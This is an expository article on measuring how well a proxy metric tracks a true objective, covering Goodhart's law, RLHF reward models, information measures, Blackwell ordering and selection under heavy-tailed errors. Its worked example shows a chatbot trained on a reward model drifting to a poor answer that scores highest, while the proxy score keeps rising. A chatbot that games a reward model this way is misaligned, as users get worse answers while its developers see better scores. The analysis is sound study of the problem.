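# Measuring how informative a proxy metric is about its true objective

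## What does it mean for a proxy metric to be informative about a true objective?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because they cannot readily observe the one they care about. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and medical trials often use tumour shrinkage as a proxy for survival. A proxy is informative to the extent that knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the true objective. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have proposed many ways to measure this. Their measures often disagree, partly because people want different things from a proxy and partly because the relation between proxy and objective can change once somebody acts on the proxy.

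### Objective, proxy and policy

The true objective, G, is the quantity we want to be high. The proxy metric, M, is the observable score that stands in for it. This notation follows *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which describes a decision maker who doesn't know enough to act on G and acts on M instead. When G and M share a scale, the discrepancy is M − G.

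For a chatbot, G is the quality of its answers as careful human judges would see it. Nobody can pay judges to read every answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, M. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. M is based on a finite number of comparisons, and it may reward features that the raters happened to like but that don't improve quality, such as a confident tone.

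A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its outputs. The chatbot is a policy, since for each prompt it gives every possible answer some probability. The reference policy, π₀, is the one whose behaviour supplied the data on which developers built or checked the proxy; here it is the chatbot before the second step. Optimisation pressure is the strength with which training or selection favours a high M. In Gans's account the developers look for the new policy π that maximises

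average of M under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(z)/π₀(z)) over outputs z drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy produces more outputs that were rare under the old one. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the old policy, so a large λ keeps the chatbot close to its old behaviour and a small λ means strong optimisation pressure.

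Regret measures the damage as the best attainable value of G minus the average value of G under the policy in use. Gans calls the same quantity "option-value loss" and applies it to a chatbot that developers train on one weighting of criteria and users judge by another.

### An example with three answers

An appendix to Gans's paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. A chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt:

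| Answer | True value G | Proxy score M | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The values of G and M come from Gans, but the probabilities are chosen for illustration (his are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02). He makes each score 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, whose levels in the three answers are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Answer C is therefore a poor answer with a lot of the feature that the reward model counts as quality.

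The reference policy earns 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.748 on average. Always giving A would earn 0.9, so the reference policy's regret is 0.152. C, the worst answer, has the highest proxy score, so a policy that maximises M earns 0.4. Its regret is 0.5, more than three times the chatbot's regret before optimisation.

Mild optimization pressure does raise the average true value, though. The solution to the training problem above multiplies each reference probability by exp(M/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. At λ = 0.03, the chatbot gives A about 95% of the time, and the average true value rises to 0.88. At λ = 0.005, it gives C 52% of the time, and the average drops to 0.64. The average falls to 0.4 as λ approaches zero, because C scores 0.02 higher than A on M, and even a small lead dominates once λ is small enough. The average of M rises throughout, so a developer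 who watched only that would miss the decline in true value.

The policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reference policy, and the one that always gives C has a divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 (both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The best policy was close to the reference policy, and training that maximises the proxy without restraint goes past it.

### A proxy is informative only for some distribution of cases

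This M looks excellent on data from the reference policy, where its correlation with G is about 0.94. If the three answers have equal probability instead, the correlation is exactly zero. Similarly, M ranks the better answer higher in 96% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, but in only a third of pairs when the answers are equally likely. Each answer's quality and score are the same in both cases, so the differences come entirely from the probabilities of the answers.

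The claim that a reward model "is informative" is incomplete unless it specifies for which cases, because a proxy can be informative on one distribution and not on another. Similarly, a formula for wind speed at a given height may work well near the ground and fail higher up, since, as Manheim and Garrabrant mention, the relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The distribution matters especially when someone optimises the proxy, because changing the policy changes the distribution. Using M to optimise the chatbot moves it away from the cases on which developers checked M.

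### Predicting, ranking and choosing

Suppose first that the goal is to predict G from M. The straight line that best fits the reference policy's answers is roughly G = 2.05 M − 0.38. It predicts 0.89 for A and 0.60 for B, both almost exactly right. It predicts 0.93 for C, whose true value is 0.4, but only one in a hundred answers is C, so this error hardly affects the average. Someone with the whole table could predict G exactly, because the three scores differ and each one identifies its answer's true value. The mutual information between M and G is therefore as high as it can be.

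Ranking is a weaker requirement than prediction because only the order matters. A score can rank cases perfectly even if it predicts poorly, as an example from Gans's discussion of weighted training shows. Let q be the probability that an event occurs, and suppose the training penalty has weight w₁ for missing the event and w₀ for a false alarm. The best score for the model to report is then w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)). With weights of 4 and 1, a true probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.8, which is a poor forecast. But the score rises whenever q rises, so the order of cases is preserved, and anyone who knows the weights can recover q.

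Choosing well has a different requirement, which is that the proxy must rank the best option first. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C would put B and C in the wrong order but still lead to choosing A, with no regret. By contrast, Gans's scores misorder only 4% of pairs under the reference policy, but every one of those pairs contains C, which the scores wrongly rank first.

If a proxy ranks all the answers correctly, the best answer gets the highest score. Choosing between random policies by their average proxy score can still go wrong, because averages depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. For example, proxy scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C rank the three answers correctly. With these scores, "always B" averages 0.9 and a coin toss between A and C averages 0.5, but the true averages are 0.6 and 0.65, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

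A proxy can carry the maximum information about G and still lead to the worst answer. This is consistent with the standard result in decision theory, which Gans uses throughout, that better information never makes a decision maker worse off on average, whatever the decision. That result assumes the decision maker interprets the signal correctly. Someone with the table would recognise that a score of 0.64 belongs to answer C and take the answer with 0.62 instead. A procedure that maximises M doesn't use this information, because it treats a higher score as a better answer everywhere. We can therefore draw conclusions about choices from a proxy's high informativeness only if we also know how the chooser will use the score.

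### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law is the idea that a statistical relation may fail once people rely on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote while at the Bank of England that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In the early 1970s he had seen estimated relations between money, incomes and interest rates break down in several countries, usually for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first mention of the law to his paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney.

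In its best-known version, Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces this modern wording to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. Neither wording specifies how bad the result will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimising the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. The three-answer example falls under the strong law.

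Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a Goodhart effect whenever optimisation causes the statistical relation between goal and proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had proposed in an earlier essay:

- Regressional: selecting for a high M also selects for the error in M. The student with the top mark in a large exam is probably good, and probably also had some luck with the questions.
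- Extremal: selection pushes M into a region where the old relation to G no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limit, and from there on the measured speed is a poor guide to damage.
- Causal: an intervention breaks or bypasses the causal path that tied M to G. A teacher who alters the grades raises the grades and leaves the learning where it was.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the reliance on M. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

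The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection, which Manheim and Garrabrant model with a threshold c. The decision maker admits only states with M ≥ c, and a higher c means more selection pressure. The causal mechanism requires someone to change the system, and the adversarial mechanism requires a second party.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's essay, argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the original law does not seem to have been about the regressional case. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, instead sorts the causes by the features named in the title. The historical objection looks right, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional case still matters for measurement because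 it affects every proxy that is not exact. The four mechanisms also differ in whether a careful analyst could have foreseen them, which matters a good deal here.

### What data from the reference policy can reveal

An analyst can detect the regressional effect in a sample of answers from the reference policy, each with its score and a gold label, meaning a direct and trusted observation of G. The analyst can use the scatter of M around G to estimate how much a given score overstates the true value. Machine learning has long dealt with a related problem, overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the objective includes performance beyond it. A test on fresh cases exposes the gap. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on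 the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur, and a modest sample may contain none of these errors.

The extremal effect is usually hard to detect because the reference policy rarely visits the region where it occurs. In the example, a sample of 100 labelled answers has a 37% chance of missing C. Such a sample almost certainly contains A and B and nothing else, so M and G correlate perfectly in it. With 300 labels, the chance of missing C drops to 5%, but the analyst then has perhaps three outliers and must decide whether to take them seriously. If the reference policy never produced C, no amount of data from it would reveal the problem. Labelling answers chosen for their high scores would reveal it quickly, but those answers are no longer a plain sample from the reference policy.

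More data of the same kind does not help to identify the causal effect either. Grades correlate with learning in the school's records whether or not a teacher is about to alter them. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution of M and G, and their predictions differ only when someone intervenes, so an analyst needs an experiment or prior knowledge of how the system works to tell them apart. The theory is unfinished on this point, and *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) names causality as a central question in formalising the law.

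The adversarial effect is the hardest to predict from old data, since the other party may not react until it learns which metric counts. In a small model by Manheim and Garrabrant, the decision maker's metric is the goal plus some noise, M = G + X, and a second agent with a different goal H selects states by the product H · X. If X is centred on zero and independent of H, this product has no correlation with H across all states, so an analyst would see no problem in unselected data. Once the decision maker keeps only states with a high M, X is positive on average among those states and the product does correlate with H, so the decision maker's own selection gives the agent its leverage. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Goodhart himself and Hennessy analysed the related case in which a machine-learning model evaluates an agent's actions. If the agents in the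 reference data did not yet know that such a model would judge them, the data record how they behaved before they had any reason to game it.

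## Which numbers express how well a proxy tracks the objective, and what does each miss?

An analyst with a sample of answers, where each answer has a proxy score M and a gold label G, usually summarizes the sample in one number. Several such numbers are in common use, and they can support different conclusions about the same sample. Each number misses any change to the proxy that leaves its value the same. For example, doubling every score does not change a correlation, so a correlation cannot be used to detect that the scores are twice as high as they should be.

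### Correlation, ranks and pairs

The Pearson correlation is

ρ = average of (G − mean of G)(M − mean of M) / (σ_G · σ_M),

where σ_G and σ_M are the standard deviations of G and M. It lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if all cases lie on a rising straight line. Adding a constant to M or multiplying M by a positive number doesn't change it. Bending the relation does, even if the order of the cases stays the same. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 for answers A, B and C rank the three correctly, but with equally likely answers their correlation with G is only 0.85.

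ρ is an average over cases, so a rare case has little effect on it unless its values are extreme. In the three-answer example, C lowers the numerator of ρ by 3% under the reference policy.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value of G and M with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Any increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking logarithms, doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't change the correlation either. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between cases. A proxy that gives two answers nearly equal scores gets the same rank correlation as one that puts them far apart in the same order, however much the answers really differ.

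Pairwise accuracy is the probability that M ranks the better answer higher, for two independently drawn answers whose true values differ. It suits reward models because their training data are also comparisons between two answers. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation τ is the same measure on another scale, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. Like Spearman's correlation, pairwise accuracy stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of M's scores or the true values, so it ignores how much better one answer is than another. Preferring the worst answer to the best one counts as a single error, the same as swapping two answers of almost equal quality.

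### Explained variance

Explained variance is the share of the spread in G that disappears once we predict G from M:

1 − average of (G − f(M))² / variance of G.

Here f is the rule that turns a score into a prediction, and the result depends heavily on it. If we use the raw score as the prediction, f(M) = M, the share of variance explained in the three-answer example is −99% under the reference policy. A constant guess of 0.748 would do better, because the scores are too low by 0.28 for A and by 0.12 for B. The best straight line explains 88%, which is ρ². The best function of any shape is E[G|M], the average of G among the answers with a given score, and it explains 100%. Statisticians call the share of variance explained by this function the correlation ratio.

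All three figures describe the same proxy on the same data, but only the raw-score version is lowered by a wrong scale. The other two don't show whether the proxy points in the right direction, because ρ² is the same for ρ = −0.94 as for ρ = 0.94, and the correlation ratio is unchanged by any one-to-one relabelling of the scores.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty without using distances between values at all. For an objective with finitely many possible values it is

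H(G) = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(G|M) is the entropy of G among cases with the same score, averaged over the scores. On its own it is hard to interpret. A remaining uncertainty of 0.1 bits is a good result if G had an entropy of 1 bit to begin with, and it means the proxy is worthless if G had only 0.1.

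Mutual information makes that comparison. Ensor and Weir (2019), in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, who study outcomes in clinical trials, define it as

I(G;M) = H(G) − H(G|M),

the amount of uncertainty about G that knowing M removes. It is zero only if G and M are independent, so it picks up relations of any shape. When the three answers are equally likely, for instance, the correlation between G and M is zero but the mutual information is 1.58 bits.

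Because of this generality, mutual information does not show whether a proxy ranks answers in the right order. It stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of M, including reversing the scores. A proxy with M = −G therefore has the same mutual information as one with M = G, although its correlation with G is −1 and its pairwise accuracy is zero. In our example, assigning the scores 0.48, 0.62 and 0.64 to the three answers in any of the six possible orders would give the same mutual information. Mutual information also does not depend on how much the values of G differ. If C's true value were −1,000 instead of 0.4, every entropy above would be the same.

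A further difficulty is that mutual information has no fixed upper limit, so a figure such as 1.2 bits gives little idea of whether a proxy is good. Medical statisticians therefore convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 with the coefficient

1 − exp(−2I), with I in nats.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association* (Pardo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) traces the information-theoretic coefficient to the statisticians Alonso and Molenberghs. The coefficient is the proportion by which knowing the proxy reduces the objective's entropy power. The entropy power of a continuous variable is exp(2h)/(2πe), where h is its entropy, and for a normal distribution it equals the variance. Trial statisticians often estimate the coefficient with a likelihood reduction factor, which compares how well models fit with and without the proxy.

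When G has only a few possible values, the coefficient can't exceed 1 − exp(−2H(G)). For a yes-or-no objective with even odds, this ceiling is 0.75, even for a perfect proxy. Alonso and Molenberghs suggest dividing the coefficient by its ceiling. In the three-answer example both are 0.77, so the corrected value is 1. A coarse proxy lowers the attainable value further. Ensor and Weir simulated a continuous proxy and a continuous outcome, then cut the proxy into two categories and the outcome into seven. Even when the underlying variables matched perfectly within patients, the estimated coefficient levelled off near 0.48. When they shared 64% of their variance, it levelled off near 0.30.

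Another problem is that very heavy tails can make entropy infinite, and subtracting a conditional entropy from infinity gives no usable number. Pardo and colleagues construct a distribution where this happens and propose a more general family of entropies that avoids it. But for normally distributed variables, the result from most members of that family depends on the standard deviations as well as on ρ, so changing the proxy's units changes its apparent quality.

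### Converting one measure into another

If G and M are jointly normal, all of these measures are functions of ρ. Given the score, G is again normal, and its variance is smaller by the factor 1 − ρ². The entropy of a normal variable with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so the difference between the entropies before and after seeing M is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

Putting this into 1 − exp(−2I) gives ρ², the share of variance explained by the best line.

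Pairwise accuracy takes a little geometry. The differences in G and in M between two independent cases are also jointly normal with correlation ρ. In standard units we can write the difference in M as X and the difference in G as ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Y, where X and Y are independent. Every direction in the plane of X and Y is equally likely, and the two differences have opposite signs in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. The probability of a wrong ranking is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, and

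pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation ρ | Variance explained | Mutual information | Pairwise accuracy | Standard deviation of G given M, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.21 bits | 66.7% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.20 bits | 85.6% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2.83 bits | 95.5% | 14% |

Each additional bit of mutual information halves the standard deviation that remains. A correlation of 0.5 leaves almost all of the uncertainty in place, and one comparison in three made with such a proxy is wrong. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles the information and reduces the error rate in comparisons from 14.4% to 4.5%. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit.

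These conversions fail when the distribution isn't normal. In the three-answer example, where the correlation is 0.94, the formulas give 1.52 bits and an accuracy of 89%, but the true figures are 1.07 bits and 96%. Anyone who reports one measure and lets readers infer the others is assuming a normal distribution.

### The data-processing inequality

Developers rarely use a raw measurement as their proxy. They round it, combine it with a threshold or feed it into another model. The data-processing inequality limits what such steps can achieve. If a new score M′ comes from M alone, perhaps with added randomness but without any further look at G, then

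I(G;M′) ≤ I(G;M).

We can prove this by counting the information about G in M and M′ together in two ways. Since M′ adds nothing once M is known, the total is I(G;M). The total is also I(G;M′) plus whatever M adds once M′ is known, which can't be negative. So I(G;M′) is at most I(G;M). Post-processing therefore can't create information about the objective, and a more informative proxy requires new observations.

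Processing a proxy can improve the outcome of optimisation even though, by the inequality, it cannot add information about the true value. Suppose we round the scores in the example to one decimal place, so that A and C both score 0.6 and B scores 0.5. Under the reference policy, the mutual information falls slightly, from 1.07 bits to 1.00, because the score no longer separates A from C. If the developers then maximise the rounded score with a vanishing penalty for leaving the reference policy, training divides the probability between A and C in their old proportions, 50 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 98% of the time. Its average true value is 0.89, against 0.4 with the unrounded score. Rounding helps here because it removes the small difference in score that led training to select C over A.

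### The example on every measure

| Measure | Reference policy | Three answers equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 96% | 33% |
| Variance explained by the best line | 88% | 0% |
| Variance explained by the best function | 100% | 100% |
| Conditional entropy of G given M | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1.07 bits | 1.58 bits |

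Every measure is high under the reference policy, even though maximising the score picks C. The measures based on linear fit and rank order drop sharply in the right-hand column, where C is no longer rare. The information-based measures stay high in both columns, and mutual information rises when the answers are equally likely because the scores then remove more uncertainty.

The mutual information is correct, because each score does identify its answer's true value. But *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) notes that the user of a signal must still decode it with the particular decision in mind, which here means converting each score into E[G|M]. A procedure that maximises M skips this step, so it makes the right choice from every possible set of answers only if E[G|M] rises with M throughout. Here E[G|M] rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.4. Mutual information does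 not depend on whether E[G|M] rises or falls with M, so no value of it can justify maximising the raw score.

An analyst also has to learn E[G|M] from gold labels, which are scarce for answers like C. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a sample for related reasons.

### The value of information

Decision theory measures a signal by how much it improves a decision. Suppose a decision maker chooses an action a, with a payoff u(a, G) that depends on the true objective. The value of the proxy is

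average over M of [max over a of E(u(a, G) | M)] − max over a of E(u(a, G)).

The first term is the expected payoff of someone who sees the score, decodes it and takes the best action. The second is the best expected payoff without the score. *Information value theory* assigns a numerical value to reducing any uncertainty, based on both the probabilities and the economic stakes of the decision.

Suppose a company can publish the chatbot's answer or send a standard reply with a true value of 0.7. Without scores, the company publishes every answer and gets an average true value of 0.748. With decoded scores, it publishes A and replaces B and C, which raises the average to 0.800, so the proxy is worth 0.052 per question. If the standard reply had a value of 0.3, the company would publish all three answers whatever their scores, and the proxy would be worth nothing, even though the mutual information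 is 1.07 bits in both cases.

We can also use this method to measure the loss from a decoding mistake. The straight line fitted to the reference policy's answers predicts 0.93 for C, so a company that relied on it would publish C along with A. It would earn 0.797 instead of 0.800, a small loss because C turns up only once in a hundred questions. If the company used the line to pick the best of the three answers, it would choose C every time and lose 0.5 compared with A. The same error therefore does much more harm when the company searches for the highest score than when it filters answers as they come.

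Knowing more bits about the objective can even go together with worse decisions by a perfectly rational agent. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example with three states of the world. States 0 and 1 have a probability of 3/8 each, and state 2 has a probability of 1/4. The agent can see one of two signals, X₁ or X₂, each of which shows 0 or 1 equally often:

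| Signal seen | Probability of state 0 | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| X₂ = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One action gives a reward of 1 in state 1, the other gives a reward of 1 in state 2, and neither gives any reward in state 0. The signal X₂ carries about 0.66 bits about the state and X₁ only 0.31. But an agent who uses X₁ gets an average reward of 1/2, while one who uses X₂ gets 3/8. An agent with no signal also gets 3/8 by always choosing the action rewarded in state 1, so X₂ doesn't help here. Rauh and colleagues explain that much of what X₂ reveals concerns state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference. A reward model could have the same fault if most of its information distinguished between answers that users find equally useless.

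The value of information is in the units of the objective, which is an advantage over bits. However, an analyst must specify the payoffs and the available actions, and recalculate the value whenever they change. The value also can't be negative, because the formula assumes correct decoding. It therefore gives the most that a proxy could be worth, but doesn't measure the damage from misusing it. To measure that damage, we have to compute the payoff of the actual procedure. In the three-answer example, maximising M gives a payoff 0.348 lower than leaving the chatbot alone.

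Some experiments are meant to gain knowledge, with no particular decision to inform. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied an information measure to the design of such experiments and contrasted it with a method of comparison by the statistician David Blackwell. Bits may well be the better unit for a general scientific survey. But a proxy used to select answers or train a model serves a decision, so the calculation should include the stakes of that decision.

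### When is one proxy better for everyone?

Blackwell's method compares signals without specifying the payoffs. One signal is at least as informative as another, in his sense, if every decision maker can do at least as well with it, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and related it to garbling, which is defined without reference to decisions. Signal N is a garbling of signal M if we can produce N from M by adding noise, without looking at the objective again.

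A garbling of M can't be better than M, because someone who has M can add the noise, obtain a signal just like N and do whatever they would have done with N. Conversely, if M is at least as good as N for every decision maker, then N must be a garbling of M, but this is much harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for objectives with two possible states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extends the result beyond the finite case.

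*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes Blackwell's theorem as in some sense stronger than the data-processing inequality. The inequality implies that garbling a signal can't raise its mutual information, but a signal with less mutual information than another isn't necessarily a garbling of it. Rauh and colleagues point out that this holds even if the other signal has more mutual information for every possible distribution of the states.

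QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* lists another condition equivalent to Blackwell's ordering: the better signal reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the other under every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy and variance are both such measures, so if Blackwell's ordering ranks two proxies, mutual information and the correlation ratio must agree with it. If mutual information and the correlation ratio rank two proxies in opposite ways, neither proxy is better for everyone.

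Most pairs of proxies are unordered, meaning that neither is better for every set of payoffs. Suppose half of all answers are good and half are bad. Check P passes every good answer and 10% of the bad ones. Check Q rejects every bad answer and 10% of the good ones. Both are right 95% of the time, and both carry 0.76 bits of information about whether an answer is good. If publishing a good answer is worth 2 and withholding a bad one is worth 1, P earns 1.45 on average and Q earns 1.40. If the two payoffs are swapped, Q earns 1.45 and P earns 1.40. Rauh and colleagues use a pair of channels with the same structure, in which each transmits a different state without error. Adding noise to P can't turn it into Q, because the noise would have to reject every bad answer P passed while keeping most of the good ones, and P's output is the same for both.

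Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, state the requirement for a two-state objective in terms of errors. For every test based on the worse signal, there must be a test based on the better signal with no more false alarms and no more misses. Two proxies that make different kinds of mistakes, such as a reward model that is good at spotting factual errors and another that is good at spotting rudeness, will usually fail this condition because neither is a noisier copy of the other.

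Even a tiny change in a signal can break the ordering. In an example by Mu and colleagues, signal P takes values between 0 and 1. It is uniform in state 0, and in state 1 its density at s is ½ + s. Signal Q is a yes-or-no signal that shows "yes" half the time in state 0 and with probability p in state 1. At p = 0.625, Q is a garbling of P, obtained by reporting only whether P exceeds ½. At p = 0.63, neither is a garbling of the other. If both states are equally likely beforehand, someone guessing the state is then right 56.5% of the time with Q and 56.25% with P, but P is still better for some other decisions.

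Proxies that are jointly normal with G are an exception. After rescaling, and reversing the sign if necessary, each one is equivalent to G plus independent normal noise. Adding more noise to the better of two proxies produces the worse one, so Blackwell's ordering ranks them all by the size of ρ. In this case one number is enough to tell which proxy is better, provided that the user decodes the score, which may help to explain why people expect one number to be enough in general.

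Repeated observations make more pairs of signals comparable. Mu and colleagues study a decision maker who sees many independent draws of each signal for the same state. They use the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart a signal's distributions are in the two states, which includes the KL divergence. In large samples, one signal is better for every decision maker exactly when all its Rényi divergences are higher. This holds for signals with bounded likelihood ratios, apart from certain borderline cases. In their example with p = 0.63, P is better once there are enough draws. The result could apply to a panel of raters who judge the same answer independently, but it doesn't help with a reward model that gives the same answer the same score each time, since a second run only repeats the first error.

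## What happens to the relation when only the highest-scoring options are kept?

The measures so far describe a proxy over a whole sample of cases, but someone who optimises the proxy discards most of that sample. The simplest model of this is selection, in which we rank the options by M, keep the top fraction α, and look at the true value of those that remain. For example, a university that admits the top 1% of applicants by exam mark is selecting with α = 0.01. A smaller α means stronger optimisation pressure.

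El-Mhamdi and Hoang study selection in an additive model,

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is the discrepancy. In most of their results ξ is independent of G, so an option's quality tells us nothing about the error in its score. They write ε for the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. Independence then gives ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to errors about half as variable as the goal. As α shrinks, the average of G among the selected options and the correlation between M and G among them can move in opposite directions, so we need to follow both.

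### Selection with normal distributions

Suppose G and M are jointly normal, and measure each in standard deviations from its own mean. The average of G among options with a given score is then ρ times that score. Averaging over all the selected options gives

mean of G among the selected = ρ × mean of M among the selected.

In a normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.9, their true values average 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40 standard deviations above the mean. This modest difference is the regressional effect.

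| Fraction kept | Mean of M | Mean of G | Correlation among the selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 3.56 | 0.43 |

The correlation falls because selection removes most of the variation in M but doesn't change how much G varies at a given score. Within the top 1%, M is a mediocre predictor of which option is best, but the group's average G is still far above the population's. A falling correlation among the top options is therefore not evidence that selection has stopped working.

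El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation tends to zero as α does, but very slowly, at the rate 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). They estimate that the proxy remains a good guide down to roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% for ρ = 0.9 and about 2 in 100 billion for ρ = 0.99. The average of G keeps rising even as α falls below this value.

### Exponential and power-law errors

The normal distribution has a very thin tail, so large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang next consider a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential distribution. If the average error is 0.1, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.94 over all options. Once the threshold m is above 1, every option needs some error to pass, and an option with true value g passes with probability exp(−10(m − g)). Raising m further multiplies all these probabilities by the same factor,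 so the mix of true values among the selected options stays the same. The top 10%, 1% and 0.01% of options all have an average true value of 0.90, and within each group the correlation between the proxy and the true value is zero.

With a power-law error, selecting harder eventually lowers the average true value of the options kept. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between proxy and true value over all options. The average true value rises to about 0.92 when the top 8% are kept. It then falls to 0.67 for the top 1 in 2,700 and 0.56 for the top 1 in 89,000, and with ever stricter selection it approaches 0.5, the average over all options.

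This happens because the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds a given level grows with that level. Here, errors above x exceed it by x/2 on average. If the score threshold is 2, an option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and the options of this kind that pass have an average score of 2.5. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 2, and those that pass have an average score of 3. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores, and raising the threshold increases their share of the selection.

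El-Mhamdi and Hoang define their two laws by this correlation among the selected options, which is close to zero under the weak law and negative under the strong one. When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the selected options tends to 1 and M becomes an excellent predictor of the goal. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative, though sometimes only under extreme selection. In one of their computed cases, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one option in four million. For a log-normal error, their numerical results show the average goal rising, falling and rising again, but they have no proof and doubt the precision of the computation. The second rise could not last, because a log-normal tail is heavy and the average of a bounded goal must therefore eventually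 return to its value across all options.

### A rule of thumb for when to stop

From the power-law case El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical warning: it can be counter-productive to keep a fraction smaller than

α = √(ρ⁻² − 1),

which is just ε again. They put the limit at about 49% for ρ = 0.9 (the formula gives 48.4%) and at 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

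This heuristic is for heavy-tailed discrepancies, and it gives only an order of magnitude. In the power-law example above, ε is 0.3, so the rule would stop at the top 30%, although the average true value keeps rising until only about the top 8% are kept. For normal distributions the rule is needlessly strict. With ρ = 0.9 it would keep roughly the top half, whose true values average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.40 for the top 1%. An analyst who knows only that ρ is 0.9 or 0.95 can't tell which of these cases applies, because the correlation gives almost no information about the tails.

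### Heavy tails in general

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for independent G and ξ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Their theorem needs the slightly stronger property that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of the two almost certainly accounts for it. If the error has this property, and the tail of G is lighter by more than a factor of t, then

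average of G among options with M ≥ t → average of G among all options

as the threshold t grows. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to the loss of the entire gain from selection, since the selected options end up no worse than unselected ones.

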